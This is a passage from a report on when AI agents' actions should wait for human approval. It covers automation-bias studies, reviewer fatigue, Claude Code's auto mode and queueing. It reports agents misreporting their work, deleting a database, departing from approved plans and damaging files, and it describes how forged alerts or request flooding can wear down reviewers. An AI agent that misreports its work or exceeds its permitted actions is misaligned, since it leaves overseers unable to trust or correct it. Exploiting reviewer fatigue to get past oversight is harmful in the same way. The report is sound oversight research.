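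This gives t ≈ 2.7 minutes. The response time does not change this answer, because it has already passed when the engineer starts. But it can easily cancel the gain. About 70 seconds of waiting cancels a net gain of $2,300, so if the engineer takes longer than that to start, a review of any length loses money.

The smooth curve is a simplification, and many real reviews probably improve in jumps as reviewers get more time. With a storage volume, for example, the review depends almost entirely on looking up the identifier. If the lookup takes three minutes, a two-minute review adds delay with no benefit. Before setting a time limit, the shop would need to measure what its reviewers catch in reviews of different lengths.

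### Who should decide during a take-off

If no review is quick enough to be worthwhile, the shop could let software make the switch without human approval. Inagaki analysed a similar choice in aviation. When an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot must either stop on the runway or continue into the air and make an emergency landing. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed known as V1, and otherwise continue. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions.

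The rule is simple, but Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, notes that pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to slow the aircraft. His probability model rests on several assumptions:

- The engine alert may be false.
- The pilot may misread the situation, or be unable to tell whether the alert is right.
- The pilot needs time to react.
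- A wrong or late decision has a cost that depends on the situation.

A pilot who cannot tell whether the alert is right may either trust it and assume the engine has failed, or distrust it and assume the engine is working. Inagaki calculates the expected loss after an alert for each policy and for an automated system, then compares the losses at different speeds.

| Speed when the alert comes | Who should decide |
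|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot |
| Closer to V1 | It depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, if the pilot may hesitate | The automated system |

Far below V1, the pilot still has time to question a false alert. Just before V1, both the pilot and the software may be unable to stop the plane in time. The take-off should then continue, but a pilot who knows that the engine failed before V1 may still try to stop. The software has the lower expected loss because it does not make that mistake. In this case it would always continue the take-off, so it would never brake against the pilot's wishes.

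Inagaki therefore concludes that neither the pilot nor the software should always have authority over the decision. The conventional "Engine failure" message means stop before V1 and go after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found that a "Go" or "Abort" message was more effective. Even with the clearer message, decisions were less accurate than when authority could pass between pilot and software.

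The result is a proof about a model, so it is only as reliable as the model's assumptions. In a real take-off, a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure. An outage at the shop has no sharp threshold like V1. Still, the analysis is a good reason to let authority depend on the time left as well as the type of action. The shop could let an engineer decide when one is at the desk, and let software run a rehearsed switch when nobody can start within a minute.

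Software that acts without asking makes its own mistakes, but it doesn't depend on a person's response. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares a car that warns an inattentive driver with one that brakes by itself. A warning prevents an accident only if the car detects the danger, detects that the driver isn't braking, and the driver then responds. Automatic braking needs only the first two steps. If the probabilities of the three steps were 0.95, 0.98 and 0.7, the warning would work 65% of the time and automatic braking 93%.

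False alarms are a drawback of automatic braking, however, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. The car could reduce false alarms by gathering information for longer, but a later warning gives the driver less time to respond. Similarly, an agent that spends five minutes diagnosing an outage before it asks for approval leaves its reviewer less time to decide.

### When the estimates are unreliable

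The formula needs a value for p, but the shop may have very little evidence for one. The regulators' advice to assume failure is useful for grading an action but not for this comparison. Setting p to 1 would value a review of the database switch at $200,000, and almost any serious action would get a gate however costly the delay. It is often easier to calculate the break-even value of p first, then ask whether the true value is likely to be higher.

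Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from an agent's benchmark results and updating the estimate after each success or failure. Suppose the shop has no benchmark, initially treats every error rate as equally likely, and then sees 20 rehearsed switches without an error. This method would put p at 1/22, or about 4.5%. But an agent with a true error rate of 14% would get through 20 rehearsals without an error about one time in twenty. To rule out the break-even rate of 10% with the same confidence, the shop would need 29 rehearsals without an error, and they would have to resemble real outages.

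An agent's error rate may also change during a task. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a file from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. The agent later reported that a login setup was missing when it was in the code the agent had inspected. A supervisor who saw the first error might reasonably raise p for the rest of the session, though one session is not enough to show that early errors predict later ones.

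Catastrophic losses are harder to handle. If a wrong switch could destroy the business and lose $400 million, even a p of one in 10,000 would make the review worth $20,000, which is what the ten-minute delay costs. At one in 100,000, the review would be worth $2,000. The shop would need about 30,000 clean rehearsals to rule out the higher rate with 95% confidence, so in practice the answer would depend on a guess about p.

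Averaging also equates a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin with a certain loss of $40,000, but owners who could afford that loss may still refuse the risk of ruin. Requiring approval would not protect them very well, because a reviewer with a detection rate of 0.5 misses half of the catastrophic errors. They would do better to change the action so that a mistake can no longer destroy the business, for example by keeping a separate copy of the data that the agent cannot reach.

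An attacker can distort the calculation by forging an outage alert, which makes waiting look expensive, or by sending a flood of requests, which lengthens the queue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* lists flooding among the known attacks on human reviewers. Both tactics make the gate look like a waste of money when the proposed action is most likely to be wrong. If every forged alert leads to a wrong switch, and 5% of genuine alerts do too, p reaches the break-even value of 0.10 once about one alert in 19 is forged.

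If the outage is fake, customers can still pay and waiting does almost no harm. The shop should judge urgency from a source that neither the agent nor an outsider can alter, such as its payment provider's own count of completed payments. If that count is normal, the software should delay the switch until an engineer has checked the alert.

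## What reviewers catch when they are hurried

The detection rate of 0.5 in the shop's calculation was invented. Real figures have to come from experiments in which people judge automated advice, some of it wrong, preferably under time pressure. Most of the useful experiments involve doctors or online volunteers, not engineers. They record two kinds of failure. A reviewer may follow wrong advice, which lowers the detection rate, or reject correct advice, which the formula counts as f(t).

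### Ten seconds with a tissue sample

Before some genetic tests, a pathologist estimates the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, because the test needs enough tumour DNA to work. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, gave this task to 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff. Each person judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI model's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images in each round. The errors came from a real model rather than being planted. The model did very well on about half the images and badly on many of the others.

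An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates with AI, or about 7%, a participant who had been right alone ended up on the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the countdown seemed to make the mistakes bigger. These estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

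The difference in size is weak evidence. With only 19 cases on each side and a wide spread, the 8.4-point gap is about 1.35 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The result across all the images is firmer. Reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 when the countdown ran, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure). Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Stuck on Suggestions* and found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the participant's own earlier estimate.

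The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it does not mean that participants caught 93% of bad predictions. The AI may not have caused all 38 switches. People often give a different answer when they repeat a difficult estimate after two weeks, and no group repeated the task without AI.

The AI also corrected 29 wrong judgements, and hurried participants with the AI were on average closer to the truth than unhurried participants without it. That is a good result for a tool meant to help pathologists, but it is less reassuring if the pathologist is there to catch the tool's mistakes.

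### A minute with a puzzle

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) planted the errors themselves, which gives something closer to a detection rate. In their second experiment, 316 people recruited online prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules for working out the best medicine. The AI recommended the best one 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some players saw a 60-second timer, which turned red at zero but did not cut them off, while others saw no timer.

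| When the advice appeared | Average time, no timer | Followed bad advice, no timer | Average time, timer | Followed bad advice, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 76 seconds | 41% | 41 seconds | 59% |
| After a first answer | 79 seconds | 36% | 55 seconds | 44% |

"Bad advice" here includes recommendations of the second-best medicine, which did treat the alien, so following that advice was a milder mistake than approving a wrong command. Even so, players who saw the advice straight away resisted 41% of bad recommendations, down from 59%.

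Under the timer, the overall score of players who had the AI fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, because the AI was usually right and agreeing with it is quick. Players without any AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. An organisation that tracked only the overall score would see little harm from the timer, although its reviewers had become much worse at stopping errors.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no significant rise in following bad advice. The timer was on in some five-minute blocks and off in others, and people who had worked through a timed block kept up the fast pace after the timer disappeared, which made the comparison between blocks less reliable. An engineer at the shop who spends the morning on outages may likewise handle the storage volumes too hastily in the afternoon.

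### Why pressure has opposite effects

Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation under time limits and another in which they relied on it less. When the time limit falls seems to matter. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) gave people spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks, and separately varied the time they had to look at a problem before seeing any advice and the time they had to reconsider afterwards. People with longer to reconsider were more likely to follow the AI, while the effect of a shorter first look depended on the task.

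A plausible explanation is that hurried people settle for whichever answer is already at hand. That is the AI's answer if its advice is on the screen from the start, or their own if they have already committed to one, and changing it takes time. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* shows how firmly people can hold to their first answers. Members of the public judged how urgently a set of symptoms needed care, then consulted a symptom-checking app. They kept their answer in 21 of the 29 cases where they were right and the app was wrong, but changed it in only 63 of the 170 cases where they were wrong and the app was right.

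One experiment does not fit this explanation well. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants answered, saw advice from an AI that was wrong half the time, and could then change their answers. In the timed condition, they earned a 50-cent bonus only if they were right within 30 seconds.

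Time pressure made participants who also read an explanation written by ChatGPT accept less of the good advice and reject less of the bad. They became worse at telling the two apart, which is different from trusting the AI more or less. They also rushed more than they had to, taking 20 seconds on average for timed answers. However, the task of detecting fake reviews was very hard. People detect them only 55% of the time, so these participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

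An approval gate resembles the first row of the table above. The reviewer sees the agent's proposal first and can usually approve it with one click. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, found that participants under time pressure prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the output was produced. Designers should therefore expect time pressure to lead to approvals, unless rejecting a request is equally easy.

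### Doctors with minutes to spare

More time helps reviewers but does not make them reliable. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result, from a simulated intensive care ward. Thirty-eight physicians each treated six mannequin patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation, which was dangerous for two of the six patients. The physicians were under no time pressure, and the researchers had allowed about seven minutes per patient.

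The physicians then had to say whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically, which is very close to what an agent's reviewer decides. They stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% counting those for which they asked for a senior opinion. But they also stopped 29% of the safe ones.

A reviewer with those two rates would save the shop almost nothing during an outage. If an engineer stopped 83% of wrong database switches and 29% of right ones, then at the earlier figures of a 5% error rate, a $400,000 loss from a wrong switch and a $60,000 loss from blocking a right one, the gate would prevent $16,600 of expected loss for each proposed switch and cause $16,530 through extra outage, before counting any loss from the delay. Engineers may well block fewer right switches than this, since the best dose in sepsis is uncertain and some of the physicians'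 objections were probably reasonable. But the unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge could have inflated the share that physicians stopped.

Subtler errors are harder to catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They had 75 minutes for six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's ordinary suggestions, and the other half a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants chose to consult the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

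The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the ordinary suggestions and in 76.1% with the faulty set. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, the doctors got about 62% of those right, even though they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

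*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a sharper contrast among nine readers of brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable dropped from 63% to 23%. The very experienced readers' share did not change, although that result rests on only 30 scan readings. For the shop, it matters a good deal whether the engineer on call at night built the payment system or joined last month.

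### Interruptions, volume and overridden warnings

Hospital work is less orderly than a timed experiment, which usually runs without interruption. A triage nurse in an emergency department has three to five minutes to combine a patient's complaint, vital signs and history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* reports that radiologists may face an interruption every 4 to 12 minutes. At that rate, a ten-minute review would typically include one or two interruptions, and after each one the reviewer would have to work out where they had stopped.

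The same article cites an estimate that doubling radiologists' reading speed raises their risk of missing something by 25%. If that is a relative increase, a radiologist who normally misses 20% of abnormalities would miss 25% at double speed. Accuracy falls much less here than in the alien puzzles, and this estimate may be closer to ordinary working conditions. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually have a pile of specimens to get through, rather than a time limit for each one.

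Reviewers with many items to check may have only seconds for each. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many still tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline grades or the kinds of answer the system handled badly.

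Prescribing software in emergency departments can warn a doctor about an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs, and the doctor can override the warning. The override may be justified if the doctor knows that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or accepts a small risk because the alternative is worse. It is a missed warning only if the danger was real and the doctor failed to take it in. The override rate doesn't distinguish missed warnings from other overrides, so somebody has to judge a sample of overrides one by one using the patients' records.

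Approval logs have the same weakness. If an agent is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of its requests, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. A manager would struggle to tell the two reviewers apart by their approval rates.

### What the remedies cost

**Explanations** are the most popular remedy but one of the least dependable. Festor and colleagues tracked the eyes of half their physicians, who looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones but paid no extra attention to the explanations and did not go back to the patient's chart to find out what was wrong. In the hotel-review experiment, written explanations raised accuracy overall, but the time limit most clearly harmed the judgement of the people who read them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that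 explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word explanation also takes 15 seconds to read, which is too long for a ten-second review.

**Judging before seeing the advice** has better evidence of working under a deadline. In the alien puzzles, it reduced how often players followed bad advice from 59% to 44% and took 14 seconds longer. Among players who tended to follow the AI too readily, accuracy on hard puzzles under the timer rose from 55% to 70%. The other players' accuracy did not improve significantly.

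At the shop, 14 seconds of outage costs about $470. Raising the detection rate by the same 15 points would save an expected $3,000 per outage. But the gain would disappear if the engineer also blocked an extra four or five correct switches in every hundred, which is a realistic risk. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, ran three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants were less likely to follow the AI's advice, even when it was correct, if they saw it only after giving a conflicting answer. Overall performance did not improve.

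*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared X-ray readings before and after AI feedback and found more encouraging results. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 among students. Whether an early judgement helps therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

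A related idea is to **ask reviewers smaller questions**. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers helped when the model was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. This pattern did not appear when people answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answer. An engineer could answer "Is the main database responding?" and "How many orders is the standby missing?" before seeing the agent's proposal to switch to the standby. Each question adds some seconds, and the study does not establish whether the benefit holds under a deadline.

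**A forced pause** lasts as long as the designer chooses. Ten seconds would cost the shop about $330 during an outage. It matters whether the pause comes before or after the advice. Haduong and Smith cite an experiment in which a delay before the advice appeared made people less inclined to anchor on it. But people in the study by Cao and colleagues followed the AI more when they had longer after seeing the advice. An "approve" button that stays greyed out for ten seconds puts the pause after the advice, and a reviewer with nothing to check may just wait.

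A second reader can be a person or another program. Two people who each catch half the errors would together catch 75% if their mistakes were independent. But both would probably see the same misleading screen, so the true figure would be lower. Someone would also have to find both people, and the response time would run until the slower one started.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a national breast-screening programme in which an AI "safety net" drew radiologists' attention to certain suspicious scans. Radiologists took a median of 99 seconds to read these, compared with 30 seconds for scans the AI had left unclassified. Part of the difference is probably because the flagged scans were harder to read. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that emergency specialists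 improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung when they had an AI second reader.

A second program can also check the first one's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of which had errors planted in ChatGPT's advice. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The signal takes perhaps a second to read, so it could suit urgent requests, but the trial did not compare hurried doctors with unhurried ones.

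An all-clear from the AI could also make people careless. In the screening programme, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans the AI had tagged as normal, so they spent the least time on any cancer it had missed.

**Checklists** are common in aviation and surgery, but none of the experiments above tested one under time pressure. A one-minute checklist would have to raise the shop's detection rate by ten points to justify the delay. It would be more likely to do so if software filled in the facts and the engineer only had to make the judgement.

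Raising the stakes for the reviewer does not seem to help much. Haduong and Smith also tried deducting 80 cents for every wrong answer, and participants who saw no explanation, or a written one, became slightly worse at keeping their correct answers when the AI disagreed.

### From scans to commands

None of these people were reviewing an agent's commands. There are good reasons to think that reviewers of agents would do worse.

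The pathologists and the puzzle players had the evidence in front of them, but an engineer has to look up a volume's identifier. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to verify. An agent's request may also come with a confident, well-written justification. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent wording or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

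Errors were also far more common in the experiments than an organisation would tolerate in a working agent. The planted errors affected between a third and a half of the cases in the hospital simulation, the Pakistani trial and the hotel-review task. Kokje and colleagues used a much more accurate system that was still wrong 7.5% of the time. They cite evidence that people rely more on a more accurate AI, even if nobody tells them how accurate it is. Relying on it more is sensible on average, but it means an engineer who has seen 500 correct requests in a row will probably look less closely at the next one.

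The engineer has an advantage over the pathologist because software can look up definite answers to many questions about a command, whereas a pathologist's estimate remains an estimate however long they look. If the approval screen showed when anyone last used the volume and how many customer records it held, an engineer might catch in ten seconds a problem that would otherwise take three minutes to find. Adding such facts to the screen would probably help more than any attempt to make reviewers more vigilant.

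### Detection rates to assume

The following are reasonable starting points for a designer who has no measurements yet. They apply to a reviewer who sees the agent's proposal first and starts reviewing at once. The last column is a judgement based on the experiments, and no study has measured it directly.

| Review time | Nearest evidence | Detection rate to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Rosbach and colleagues: reliance on the AI rose, but the share of wrong advice caught is unknown | 0 |
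| 1 minute | Swaroop and colleagues: players resisted 41% of bad advice in an average of 41 seconds | At most 0.4 if everything is on the screen, and 0 if the reviewer needs a longer lookup |
| 10 minutes | Festor and colleagues: physicians stopped 83% of extreme errors. In the Pakistani trial, doctors got about 62% of faulty cases right | 0.8 for glaring errors, 0.6 for plausible ones |

Assigning zero to a ten-second review is deliberately harsh. A reviewer might well notice "delete all" in that time, but a software rule would detect it more reliably. A ten-second approval should not count as a safeguard until someone has shown that it catches something.

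The differences between the rows are largely guesswork. Rosbach et al. and Swaroop et al. each compared a timed condition with an untimed one, so neither study can show how detection rises from ten seconds to a minute to ten minutes on the same task. The experiments also don't cover errors as rare as one in a thousand, or an engineer who has just woken up. All the figures should probably be lower in those conditions, but there is no good basis for estimating how much lower.

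The shop's invented rate of 0.5 after four minutes falls between the second and third rows, so it is not absurd. But the engineer spends three of those minutes checking the state of the two databases. If the shop cut the review to one minute without putting that information on the screen, it should assume they would catch nothing.

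## Choosing which actions wait for approval

Requiring approval for every action can catch fewer dangerous actions than requiring it for only a few, because each request adds to approval fatigue. In 2026 a large experiment measured how often people stop a dangerous command that arrives among routine ones.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally required users to approve commands and file changes. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for individual and team subscribers to "auto mode", in which a separate language model checks risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every type of subscription.

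Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) sets out the evidence for the change, including a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Testers refused it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts give the full breakdown:

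| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers caught six of them. Under these conditions, adding a person behind the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The most likely reason is habit or tiredness, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Fewer prompts alone would not have made testers good reviewers, because they missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on.

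The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that no command could do real damage there. Developers might well be more careful with their own company's database. The study also doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was testing its own product, which is more useful to customers if it can run for hours without interruption.

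Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

People did much better in an experiment with plainer approval requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. Each request described the action in everyday language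 and included the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas a coding agent usually displays a raw command.

For a second group in the same experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9%, so cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not help. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. Removing prompts can only restore attention that the prompts had used up, and it does not help a person who cannot tell from the prompt what is wrong.

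### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click through by reflex. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

Like the rate at which doctors override drug warnings, the 97% approval rate does not by itself prove inattention. Users who read every word would also approve 97% of commands if the other 3% were unacceptable. The planted commands are much better evidence because the right response to them is known.

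Developers' own accounts also suggest inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant. Careful code review offers little protection against a bad command, because a deletion may leave no trace in the code.

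Among these developers, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

Software that learns from approvals can weaken oversight. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. An agent that stops asking about a type of command after its user has approved it twenty times may be treating careless clicks as permanent permission.

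Users who get too many prompts also switch them off, so requiring approval for every action may result in no review at all. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do.

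### Reviewing plans instead of commands

Many coding agents can write a plan before they start work and ask the user to approve it. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. With a plan, users can compare what the agent is trying to achieve with what they wanted. They also review it only once, before the agent has changed anything, when it is easy to ask for something different.

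The 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design or want one more feature, and Anthropic did not plant dangerous steps in the plans. People also rejected plans less often in at least one other system. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a system in which engineers approved 82% of the successfully generated plans.

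Plan review can become a formality too. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited their time on them or just approved them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. That is reasonable for code in a repository, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

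Plausible plans can mislead even people who are paying attention. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Taking part in planning and execution helped users fix some mistakes, but plausible plans led them to trust agents that were wrong. In some tasks, users' changes made the plan worse.

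A better layout of the plan may help. Waypoint, built by Felder and colleagues, splits a plan into phases, shows its assumptions and lets the developer challenge each one. In a comparison with ordinary plan modes, 16 developers focused more of their comments on how the software should behave and how to verify it. They felt more in control but took longer. The comparison did not test whether they caught more planted errors.

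An agent may also depart from an approved plan. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, which found that the agents often departed from the plans they were given. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing routine work in a test environment, so a plan for that work would probably have looked harmless.

Plan review therefore suits questions of purpose and scope, but the individual commands still need checking. Software can do much of that if the plan is specific. The instruction "delete old volumes" leaves the agent to choose the targets. If the plan lists eight volume identifiers, ordinary code can allow those eight deletions and block any others.

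One approval at the start of a long task may not be enough. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, intermediate checks saved the most time when the agent had gone wrong early, and 77% of participants disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. Participants judged the results of several steps at once, which is easier to do well than judging every command.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

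Emre Turan, an independent researcher, has modelled how requests wear a reviewer down. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026), a reviewer's reliability depends on how many requests they have already handled:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance of catching a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of requests so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests, then r falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, r falls to 50% after 50 requests and to 20% after 65.

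Turan combined this reviewer with an automated guard that scores the risk of each action, lets low-scoring actions through and sends the rest to the reviewer. A dangerous action can get through if the guard allows it or if the tired reviewer approves it. The table shows the results for 125 coding-agent actions that Turan had labelled by hand.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to the reviewer |
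|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, safety rises and then falls as the share of actions sent to the reviewer grows. No person reviewed the actions, and Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire. Anthropic's testers also got worse with more prompts, which fits the general idea, but they started at about 17%, not 100%.

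Skipping reviews to keep a reviewer from tiring helps only if the dangerous requests are still likely to be reviewed. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 faces 100 requests, one of which is dangerous and could be anywhere in the list. By Turan's formula, reviewing all 100 gives a 56% chance of catching it. If a guard removes 70 requests at random, the reviewer stays fresh but will probably never see the dangerous one, and the chance falls to 30%. If the guard removes 70 but still sends the reviewer 83% of dangerous actions, the chance is 82%.

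The best share for a working system is presumably much lower than the best shares in the table, which should not be used as targets. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and about two-thirds of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary work.

The underlying idea is much older than AI agents. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure. In 2018, Madras and colleagues objected that this approach ignores how good the human is. They proposed "learning to defer", in which the system also estimates whether a person would do better on the case.

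Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treated human effort as a fixed budget to divide among cases. They tested this on eye photographs used to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and an algorithm about 4%. When the algorithm handled the cases it was likely to get right and doctors spent their effort on the rest, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so the time doctors spent on those was wasted.

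Later work accounted for human workload and fatigue. Alves and colleagues capped the workload of each of nine simulated fraud analysts and reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated an expert who improved during a short warm-up and then tired, and trained a system to account for this when assigning cases. The system outperformed methods that assumed constant performance. Turan credits both papers and applies their ideas to agents' actions. Of these studies, only the one on eye disease used real experts' judgements.

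### How a queue builds up

Requiring approval for every action also makes urgent requests wait behind trivial ones. If each review takes two minutes on average, one reviewer can handle 30 requests an hour, but the queue is already long when 27 arrive each hour.

| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes |
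| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |

These figures come from a standard formula for one reviewer who takes requests in order. It assumes that requests arrive at random and review times vary widely. The average wait in hours is u ÷ (s − a), where u is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews, s is the number of reviews the person can do per hour, and a is the number of requests that arrive per hour. For 27 requests per hour, the average wait is 0.9 ÷ (30 − 27) = 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes.

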